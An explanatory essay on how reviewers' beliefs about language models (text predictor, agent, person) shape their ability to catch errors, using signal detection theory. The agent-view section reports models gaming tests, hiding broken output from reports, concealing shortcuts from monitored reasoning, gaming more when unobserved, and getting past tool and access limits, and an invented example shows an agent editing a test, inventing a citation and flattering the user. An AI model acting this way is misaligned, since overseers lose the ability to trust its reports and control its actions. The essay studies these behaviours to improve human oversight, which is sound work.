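# How overseers' mental models of language models affect their ability to catch errors

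## Mental models, trust and the measurement of error detection

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces its own text, such as answers, summaries, computer code, or commands to other software. Some of this output is wrong, so people review it. These reviewers, or overseers, hold different beliefs about what a language model is. Some think of it as a device for continuing text, some as an agent with goals, and some as something like a person. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether these beliefs affect which mistakes reviewers catch.

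Suppose a teacher asks a model when a cell copies its DNA during meiosis, the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm. The model answers fluently, and with the right vocabulary, that the copying takes place in prophase I. The cell actually copies its DNA earlier, in the S phase of interphase, before the division starts. A teacher who knows the stages well will reject the answer whatever they believe about language models. A teacher who half remembers them has to decide whether to look it up, and that decision might depend on what they believe about the model. They may accept a confident answer without checking if they think of the model as a well-read colleague, but will see it as weak evidence if they think the model only produces likely words.

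Companies that develop language models pay people to rate outputs, and train the models on those ratings. Professionals check a model's work before they use it, but sometimes they do so badly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Other reviewers approve a model's actions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how software can treat a model's output as a command, such as a database query, run it, and feed the result into the model's next input. A person supervising such a system may have to judge a step before it happens. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to an automated decision process does not in itself lead to better outcomes.

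Raters who work on training have an influence that other reviewers lack, because their judgements change the model. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good responses and on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the preferences. In the common version, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and records which is better, producing a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, a separate program that gives higher scores to the kind of output raters preferred. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Lin stresses that this adjustment changes the same weights (the numbers inside the model) that encode its knowledge and skills, so it can't be removed afterwards like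 a filter. A rater who prefers a wrong answer because it sounds confident pushes the model slightly towards answers of that kind.

### What a mental model is

In psychology, a mental model is the set of beliefs a person uses to predict and explain how something will behave. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) distinguishes the system itself from the conceptual model, which is the accurate description that engineers or teachers devise, and from the mental model, which is the description that users carry in their heads. Users' mental models are incomplete and unstable, and they need not be technically correct, but they have to work well enough to act on.

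Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators think aloud as they did arithmetic. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results because she was afraid of wiping the calculator's memory. The extra presses took almost no effort, and one rule that worked on every calculator meant people did not have to remember how each one behaved. Reviewers of language models may well have similar habits, such as checking every number but none of the prose.

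Norman also pointed out that a researcher's description of someone's mental model is itself only a model, which the researcher has to build from observation and experiment. This matters for almost every study of beliefs about AI. A person who strongly agrees on a survey that a chatbot has intentions has given the researcher a clue to their mental model, but they may rely on different beliefs when they check the chatbot's output.

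Research on human-computer interaction added a distinction between knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, call the first a functional model and the second a structural one. They gave 62 people a music recommender to use for five days. Half received an extra 15-minute explanation of how the program chose songs, including how it decided that two artists were similar. This group did better on a test of understanding, both at the start and after the five days. Across the study, participants whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. This is some evidence that mental models affect what people can do with a system, although being satisfied with a music recommender is very different from catching a false statement.

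A follow-up, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), used two terms from logic to grade explanations. An explanation is sound to the extent that its content is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The terms are also useful for describing beliefs, because a true but incomplete belief can mislead.

Three views of language models recur. On the text-predictor view, a model continues text with likely words and does not check them against the world. On the agent view, it pursues goals and chooses means to them. On the person view, it has a human-like mind, character or social role. Lin treats slogans such as "just autocomplete" and "proto-agents" as folk theories, meaning informal explanations that guide how people act, and finds them among researchers and policymakers as well as the general public. Lin mainly objects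 that these theories are incomplete. "Just autocomplete" describes the first stage of training fairly well, but it leaves out the later training and the tools that developers attach to the finished model. The three views are compatible, and they can shift. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that the way short videos presented the models changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to them.

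All three views concern what the system is. A reviewer also has beliefs about where it fails, and these can vary independently. Two people might agree that a model merely predicts text, but only one might trust it to name capital cities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied beliefs about where a system fails, defining a mental model by how able a person thinks the AI is and which problems they think are hard for it. Its 203 paid online participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how many an AI system, or another person, would get right. Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less across subjects than a human's. The data come from January 2023, when most people had little experience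 of chatbots, so the size of the gap may have changed. The method is still useful because it measures expectations about performance without asking people what they think an AI is. A reviewer holding any of the three views can know a good deal about a model's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

### Trust and reliance

Many experiments on beliefs about AI measure trust, usually by asking people to rate it. Trust is a willingness to depend on something because one expects good results from it, while reliance is the act of using the output. Ibrahim and colleagues stress this difference because the two are only loosely linked. *Trust in automation*, a much-cited review by Lee and See, argued that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully, as language models are. But people also rely on systems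 to save time or reduce their workload. A programmer can distrust generated code and still merge it at the end of a long day. An experiment in which a belief raises trust ratings therefore doesn't establish whether anyone accepted more wrong answers.

Reliance is also hard to measure. The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer agrees with the model's, but this counts people who would have given the same answer unaided. Researchers can do better by asking for each person's answer first, then showing them the model's and recording how often they switch. For numerical estimates, they can measure how far each person moves towards the model's answer. These methods suit single questions with one right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few studies of reliance on language models had mostly used true-or-false judgements of factual statements, whereas real users exchange several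 messages with a model and may keep one paragraph of its answer but discard the next.

Kraus et al. (2019), writing about automated driving, describe calibrated trust as trust that matches what the system can actually do. Users who trust a system more than this tend to over-rely on it and accept wrong outputs. One form of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Users who trust the system too little reject good advice.

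Calibrated trust alone does not make someone a good reviewer. If a model is right nine times in ten and a reviewer believes exactly that, the reviewer's overall trust is perfectly calibrated, but they may have no idea which answers are wrong.

### Telling errors apart from suspicion

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. It is nearly useless without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs marked as wrong, because a reviewer who marks everything as wrong catches every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, converts these two rates into two more informative measures. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, provided that someone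 first chooses a standard of fairness.

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. In the meiosis example this might be a vague feeling that the stages are out of order. The amount varies from one output to the next, but wrong outputs give more of it on average than correct ones, and the reviewer calls an output wrong whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average for wrong outputs and the average for correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates:

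d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to call outputs wrong, a negative c means the reviewer is inclined to call them wrong, and a c of zero means the reviewer has no bias either way.

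Confusing sensitivity with the criterion leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually their criterion has changed rather than their ability to tell faulty items from good ones, so measures to improve that ability don't correct the problem.

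*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a system of language models that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with false ones at least two points away. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. An error counted as caught when an expert rated their agreement at 2 or lower on a five-point scale. The experts' catch rate was 44% on the 26 valid planted errors, and their false-alarm rate was 10% on 80 correct scores.

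Sensitivity is then z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.13. The criterion is about 0.72, so these experts were distinctly reluctant to call a score wrong. With the same sensitivity but a criterion of zero, they would catch about 71% of the errors and raise false alarms on about 29% of the correct scores.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
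| Experts as measured | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Same sensitivity, neutral criterion | 71% | 29% | 1.13 | 0 |
| Same false alarms, higher catch rate | 71% | 10% | 1.85 | 0.36 |

The reviewers in the second row are merely more suspicious, although the first column alone makes them look as good as those in the third. The twelve experts made 312 judgements of planted errors and 960 of correct scores, so shifting to a neutral criterion would catch roughly 85 more errors but raise about 180 more false alarms, and the share of right verdicts would fall from about 79% to 71%. That might still be worthwhile where a missed error could do great harm, as with an agent about to delete a database, but it would not show that the reviewers had learned anything about the model's mistakes. If people in an experiment are told "this is only a text predictor" and their catch rate rises, readers need the false-alarm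 rate to tell whether they learned about the model's mistakes or only became more suspicious.

The calculation assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, and it pools twelve people who may have differed in both sensitivity and criterion. These assumptions can be partly checked because the experts rated their agreement from 1 to 5, so the researchers could compare the full range of ratings as well as count those of 2 or lower. Under these assumptions, a sensitivity of 1.13 implies that a randomly chosen planted error will receive lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct score about 79% of the time, and Dong and colleagues measured 77%.

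To produce a preference label, a rater compares two outputs and chooses the better one, which requires no threshold, unlike accepting or rejecting a single output. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that results on forced-choice tasks therefore reflect sensitivity alone, as long as the rater does not favour one position from the start. A belief that made a rater equally suspicious of every output would change how many outputs the rater rejected, but not the preference labels. It would change the labels only if it changed how the rater weighed one output against the other.

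The catch rate in the EduPanel study also depended on the type of error. Experts caught 29% of the false scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, and they noticed undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism. The researchers left out planted errors that required outside knowledge to spot, but an error in one of the videos suggests that these can be much harder to catch. The video placed DNA replication in prophase I, the same mistake as in the meiosis answer above. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it alone, while the AI judge flagged it. One expert remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge the point, and no belief about language models would have supplied that knowledge. Dong and colleagues did not ask the experts how they understood the judge, so their study shows how to measure error detection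 but not how beliefs about the judge affect it.

It also shows why noticing an error and acting on it need separate measurements. Experts revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the system's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. Their agreement ratings show that they could often tell the two apart, although the revision rates alone would suggest that they hardly could. In this design, keeping one's own score was often the right response to a bad suggestion, so the low revision rate does not indicate negligence. In other jobs, an error goes through if the overseer does nothing. If a reviewer doubts a generated citation but files the brief anyway, a study that recorded only the doubt would count that as a success.

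## What reviewers look for when they see a text predictor, an agent or a person

Few reviewers have time to check every sentence of a long report or every line of a program, so they look hardest at the parts they expect to be wrong. Their expectations depend partly on what they think produced the work. Reviewers may see a language model as a text predictor, an agent or a person. Each view has serious defenders, and each draws attention to different faults.

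### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance ignores what the thing is made of and assumes it will do what it was built to do. A person can expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

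A chess computer shows why the intentional stance is useful. Nobody could predict its next move by tracing currents through its circuits, and reading its program would take far too long, but a decent player can often predict the move by working out which one is best. Dennett thought this kind of success was what justified talk of a machine's beliefs and goals. A person can therefore describe the same computer as both a search program and an opponent that wants their bishop, without contradicting themselves.

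People often take the intentional stance towards gadgets. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", and considers such talk harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask a watch to do better next time. It is harder not to take such talk seriously with language models, because telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its answers to reasoning problems, as we would expect with a pupil but not with a gadget.

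In these terms, the text-predictor view is the design stance, applied mainly to the first stage of training. The agent view is the intentional stance, and the person view adds many human traits to it, such as manners and a wish to be liked. The physical stance doesn't help a reviewer, who cannot predict an answer by working through billions of weights.

Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that a machine is rational and so predicts that it will make a good move. When a chess computer throws away its queen, they can only suppose that it wanted something else or misjudged the position, whereas an engineer taking the design stance might find a bug. Reviewers are looking for mistakes, so the stance that best predicts a model's successes may be a poor guide for them.

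### The text-predictor view

The best-known slogan for this view, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes their definition of such a model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Lin points out that this was one part of a broader critique, which also covered the size of the models, the sources of their data and the harm that synthetic text can do.

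Shanahan argues that someone who prompts a language model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, it continues with "the Shire". Armstrong was a real person and the Shire is an imaginary place, which matters a great deal to anyone who uses the answers, but the model performs the same operation in both cases.

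Shanahan then compares a simple chatbot with a man named Bob. Both correctly answer that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. Bob knows that a person asked him and what she wants to find out, and if she doubts him he can look it up. The chatbot can do none of this. It may have learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan argues that this is different from knowing where Burundi is. One reply is that a large enough network might develop internal mechanisms that count as knowledge. Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but insists that the model on its own cannot check its words against anything outside itself.

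A reviewer who sees the model as a text predictor will expect it to make things up fluently. A citation has a standard form, with surnames, a year and a sober title, and a text predictor can produce that form whether or not the work exists. Good prose is therefore no evidence of good content, a warning that reviewers seem to need. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several language models over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-formed wrong answers pass, and plausible-looking citations helped to hide the errors. The study did not examine what the evaluators believed about the models, so it shows that fluent errors can mislead reviewers, but not that the text-predictor view protects against them.

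The view also leads a reviewer to expect self-contradiction. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example from text written by a GPT-3 model. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then two sentences later says she always made it for them when they were a child. Each statement is natural by itself. Current models rarely contradict themselves so openly, but a reviewer with this view might still check the summary of a long report against the tables further down.

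The reviewer should also check each step of an argument, even when the argument looks orderly. If a prompt shows that "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" to "spluffy", a model will complete "crick, crack" with "cruck". Shanahan suggests that models handle many reasoning problems in the same way, by completing the pattern of a worked argument, and warns that this process doesn't guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion.

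This view would not have led anyone to expect most of what language models can now do, such as proving major theorems and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A reviewer who thinks of them as autocomplete may reject sound work, catching more errors but also raising more false alarms. Lin gives the smaller example of GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT still works by predicting the next token, so a reviewer could not have known from that description alone which score to expect.

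Shanahan's text-predictor argument concerns the bare model, which only turns text into probabilities for the next token. A deployed system may also search the web, run code or pass a proof to a program that checks every step, so it can compare its output with something outside itself. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. He says that a simple chatbot cannot go and see whether a pot is full of water, but that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies. A reviewer can consistently think that a text predictor wrote a proof and that the proof is correct because a checker verified it, while still doubting the unchecked English summary that came with it. A reviewer who understands the text-predictor view this way can ask of every statement whether anything in the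 system checked it.

The text-predictor view is less useful for explaining errors that seem to serve a purpose. If a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails, saying that it produced likely words explains little. Shanahan's discussion of RLHF partly fills the gap. He imagines a politician named Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. A raw model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity, but if raters have rewarded neutral answers, it will produce something like "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's account, we are asking the trained model which likely words users and raters would most approve of. By the same reasoning, a model that developers have rewarded for passing tests will tend to produce whatever passed tests during training. But a reviewer who reasons like this is asking what the training rewarded, which is close to the agent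 view.

### The agent view

Andreas also begins from next-word prediction, but he argues that language models sometimes form a rough, partial representation of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He claims that this representation then shapes the text the model produces, much as people's intentions shape what they say. People write with beliefs and goals, so a program can predict their text better if it infers what sort of person is writing. For example, to plausibly continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to infer what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe, although hardly anyone in its training data holds that opinion.

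To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the equal mixture in the training data. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

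Andreas describes a similar result from an earlier experiment with real text. Researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and predicted this with 92% accuracy on film reviews. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by setting that unit to a high or low value.

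According to Andreas, the encyclopedia network has no consistent beliefs as a whole, because its articles may contradict each other, but it can imitate a particular author once the context has selected one. He says language models have beliefs and goals, where they have them at all, only in the sense that a robot's planning software does. His account also implies, though he does not say so, that if a report relies on a false assumption early on, the later passages will probably fit it, because a writer who held that assumption would have written them that way. Internal consistency is then weak evidence of truth, and a reviewer who looks only for contradictions will miss these errors.

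People who supervise coding agents base the agent view more on the later stages of training. In those stages, developers reward a model for completing tasks, often by running automatic tests on its work, and the model may learn to do whatever earns the reward. A reviewer with this in mind expects shortcuts, gamed tests and reports that overstate what the agent did.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *why do models task game*, describes such a case. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web page draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. A script on the agent's machine tested the speed and compared the charts with the originals, but the automatic checks on submitted code tested neither. The agent was supposed to submit its changes if it got under the limit and undo them if it did not. In one run, it had a version that took 224 milliseconds and matched the original charts completely, and another that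 took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output. It submitted the faster one. It had noted in its written reasoning that the automatic checks would not catch the difference, and it did not mention the damage to the charts when it described its changes. Only 2 of 77 runs went this way.

The written reasoning revealed what the agent was doing in that run, but reviewers cannot rely on this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of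 shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned ones at the end as at the start. The run was small and was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A reviewer checking for shortcuts therefore has to look at the work as well as the explanation.

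Outside such experiments, agents have also worked around obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude seems to have met a barrier and searched for another route, the kind of behavior a supervisor who sees the model as an agent would watch for.

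This way of describing a model makes it easy to supply a motive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes earlier, more serious incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such attributions are uncertain. To interpret an action as intentional, an observer has to find a belief and a desire that fit it. With animals, the observer can at least guess the desire, since most of them want to eat, escape, fight or mate. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the belief and the desire, so many explanations fit the same action. An agent that shortens a link to get past a limit may look evasive, but shortened links are common on the web, and the agent could have learned this as a routine fix from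 its training data.

The Alignment Forum post found something similar in misleading reports. Often the model's reasoning contained no plan to deceive, only a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done." A reviewer who searches for such a plan will not find one in these cases, and may pass the report. A reviewer who expects every error to serve a purpose may also overlook a misplaced decimal point, because an agent would gain nothing from it.

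Supporters of the agent view can reply that people can test for goals. Behaviour directed at a goal should change when circumstances change what will achieve it, while a fixed habit should not. According to the Alignment Forum post, DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks more or less often depending on whether it believed anyone was watching, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. Some models also kept improving their code after a message that the job was closed and needed no further work, which is hard to explain as following instructions. The post presents the result on oversight as proof that the effect exists, and makes no claim about how much gaming it explains.

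Even good evidence that a model has a goal may not show which goal it has. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents involved models with long-term plans, and thinks current models mostly seek reward or a good grade. But he warns that a model with a long-term aim could behave in exactly the same way. Someone reviewing a single piece of code doesn't need to know which goal the model has, because in either case they need to open the test file and see what changed. The difference matters more to someone deciding whether the agent should work unsupervised.

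### The person view

In *Co-Intelligence* (2024), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School advises readers to treat AI like a person, without claiming that it is one, and to tell it what kind of person to be. The advice is practical because people already know how to brief a colleague, ask for a second draft and query a strange answer. Anthropic has given the view some technical support by describing how it trains Claude to have a character, with traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and then trained further to play a consistent character, should be predictable in some of the ways people are.

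A reviewer who sees the model as a person can use what they know about people to predict its behavior, even in situations nobody has described in advance. For example, they can guess that a polite assistant will be slow to contradict the boss, so they expect flattery. They also expect the model to stay in its role. If the user has asked for an expert, they expect the model to keep sounding like one even where its knowledge runs out.

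This view has a trusting version and a more sceptical one, which lead reviewers to treat a model's statements about itself in opposite ways. If a model is like a colleague, "I double-checked the figures" is testimony, which most people would accept from a colleague. But if the model is playing the part of a colleague, it would produce that sentence because a conscientious assistant would say it, and the reviewer can't infer from it whether any checking took place. *Existential Conversations* describes role play as a way to understand these systems and observes that many language models will discuss their own supposed consciousness. Shanahan, who generally warns against describing models in human terms, thinks that doing so is less harmful when people frame the model's behaviour as role play.

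Human competence, however, is a poor guide to machine competence. People's abilities tend to go together, so a lawyer who can write a polished brief can usually be relied on to know whether the cases in it exist. Skill at one task is weaker evidence of skill at another in a language model, which Shanahan describes as a patchwork of superhuman and less-than-human capacities. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) lists the resulting mistake among the risks that earlier writers had attributed to human-like descriptions: a user sees a system handle data well and assumes that it will be equally good at complex decisions or ethical judgements. A reviewer who makes this mistake samples the hard parts of the work, finds them excellent, and stops checking too soon because they assume the easy parts are fine.

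Mollick's advice can still work if the reviewer treats the model as a new colleague whose strengths are still unknown, rather than as a typical member of a profession. It would also be unfair to blame only the person view. In the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues, participants expected an AI's performance to vary less across subjects than a human's. If reviewers think the same way, giving up the comparison with people could make them expect the model to be even more uniform. Still, treating the model as a colleague gives reviewers no account of which strengths go with which weaknesses in a machine.

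### One report, three readings

The invented example below applies the three views to a single piece of work, to make them easier to compare. Its predictions about reviewers are based on reasoning, not data.

A developer asks a coding agent to speed up an online shop's search page and to cite a published source for whatever method it uses. The developer says the database is the bottleneck, but the delay actually comes from a loop in the shop's own code. The agent adds a database index and rewrites part of the search code, including the loop, so the page gets faster. One test then fails because the results are no longer sorted by price, and the agent edits the test to accept any order. It reports that the database was the bottleneck, "as you suspected", and that all tests pass, and it cites a 2019 conference paper that does not exist.

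| Fault | Text-predictor view | Agent view | Person view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Flags it, because the form of a citation is easy to produce without a source | May flag it as a cheap way to satisfy the request | Probably misses it, because competent colleagues rarely invent papers |
| Edited test | Probably misses it, because the statement that all tests pass is true | Flags it, because passing the tests is what counts as success | Depends on how far the reviewer trusts the colleague |
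| Agreement with the false premise | May flag it, because the answer continues the user's own text | May flag it, if the reviewer thinks the agent seeks approval | Flags it, because subordinates often agree with whoever gives the orders |

The edited test is the hardest of these faults to find by reading the report. A reviewer with the text-predictor view might reasonably ask whether the claim that all tests pass had been checked, rerun the tests, and see them all pass. To catch the fault, they have to compare the test file with its earlier version. They will only think of this if they suspect, as the agent view would lead them to, that the agent might have changed the tests as well as the code.

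The trusting version of the person view makes the invented citation harder to catch. The agent has just written working code and described it clearly, and a human engineer who could do that would have no trouble finding a real paper. A reviewer who reasons from human abilities will therefore be most confident in the citation when the rest of the work is at its best. The agent view does better only because the developer happened to ask for a source. A reviewer looking for motives would have had less reason to check the citation if the agent had added it unprompted.

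Any of these reviewers could miss that the model agreed with a false premise, because the page did become faster and the developer's theory seems to have been right. A reviewer who sees the model as a person at least has a reason to discount the words "as you suspected". To test the theory, the reviewer would have to time the database separately from the shop's code.

For the "may flag" entries, much depends on which version of a view the reviewer holds. A reviewer who believes only that models produce likely words has little reason to expect flattery, while one who has followed Shanahan's argument about Boris Frump will expect answers that please raters and is better placed to notice flattery. If an experiment only told participants "this is a text predictor", researchers would not know which version participants had in mind.

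Each view would also raise its own false alarms. The text-predictor reviewer will waste time checking obscure papers that turn out to exist. The person-view reviewer may discount the agent's agreement with a developer who was right. The agent-view reviewer will be suspicious of every change to a test, although some tests are wrong and need changing. One task in the Alignment Forum post includes a test that requires 7 not to be prime, which no program that identifies primes correctly can pass. If the agent in the search-page example had corrected a test like that and explained why, a reviewer who treated all edited tests as cheating would have rejected good work. So a view could help a reviewer catch more faults of one kind without making the reviewer better at telling those faults from good work.

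A reviewer could look for all three faults. This takes more time, but some evidence suggests that the faults occur together. The Alignment Forum post compared many models and found that those that cheated more often on agent tasks also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. The post describes this as weak evidence of a general tendency and suggests that developers' priorities might explain both behaviors. A correlation across models does not establish that the faults occur together within a single report, but a reviewer who has found an invented citation could reasonably check the test file as well.

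Reviewers would miss some errors whichever of these three ways they saw the model. Suppose the agent had also misread a log and reported a delay in seconds as one in milliseconds. A reviewer looking for reward-seeking, flattery or invention would have little reason to check that line, because the mistake earns no reward, flatters nobody and concerns a log the agent could read. Experience of how this particular agent handles log files might lead them to check it.

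### Lin's alternative to parrots and minds

Lin argues that the choice between a parrot and a mind is false because both sides confuse competence with agency. People who see a mind take fluent writing or strong performance as evidence of beliefs, feelings and stable goals, while those who see a parrot treat next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that the system has no access to meaning. In Lin's view, current models have real but limited functional understanding. They can use information appropriately across many tasks, but they lack unified beliefs and intentions and the kind of understanding that comes from living in the world. Lin prefers to call them simulators of discourse and task performance.

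For reviewers, the practical part of Lin's proposal is to ask which concrete tasks a system can do reliably and what kinds of agency people attribute to it without noticing, rather than whether it has a mind. Lin also wants any claim about a model to specify the whole system, including its instructions, its tools and the information it can retrieve. In the search-page example, a reviewer would want to know whether the agent could search for papers. If it could not, the citation came from the model's weights and needs checking, whatever the reviewer's view of the model. The reviewer would also ask whether the agent had permission to edit the tests. Lin would let the reviewer say that the agent "wanted" the tests to pass if this meant something specific, such as that the agent tends to change tests it cannot satisfy.

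Lin supports the emphasis on whole systems with two trials of medical diagnosis. In a randomised trial from 2024, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial with the same cases and scoring, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the new procedure, since by this account the model had not changed.

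These trials measured the quality of diagnoses, not how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught, and Lin does not report what the doctors believed about GPT-4. The trials suggest that people can get more from a model without first deciding what it is. Lin's article offers an argument and a set of diagnostic tools, but it does not test whether Lin's questions would help reviewers catch more mistakes. Reviewers may need to treat the word "simulator" as cautiously as the slogans it replaces, because someone who hears that a model simulates a careful engineer could conclude that the engineering is fake, or that it is nearly as good as a real engineer's.

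## The view that knowing where a model fails matters more

A reviewer who has noticed that a coding agent often confuses seconds with milliseconds will check the units in its reports, whether they see it as a text predictor, an agent or a person. Cases like this suggest a rival view that reviewers need to know where a model tends to fail, and that their beliefs about what it is don't matter.

Signal detection theory gives this position some support. A general belief that models are unreliable shifts only the reviewer's criterion, which is how readily they judge an output to be wrong. Knowing where a model fails lets the reviewer assign different risks to different outputs, so it can raise their sensitivity, which is how well they distinguish errors from correct outputs.

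### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define a model's error boundary as a function. It takes an input x and the model's answer h(x), and returns whether the answer is correct:

f(x, h(x)) → correct or incorrect

The person's mental model is a simpler function of x′, the features of the input that the person can see:

m(x′) → trust or do not trust

The reviewer misses an error when m returns "trust" but the answer is wrong, and raises a false alarm when m returns "do not trust" but the answer is right. The person and the model may also have different information. For instance, a doctor might know that a patient skips their medication when the hospital's records do not show it. Neither function describes what the model is. Bansal and colleagues accept that beliefs about how a system works matter too, but they study beliefs about when it errs.

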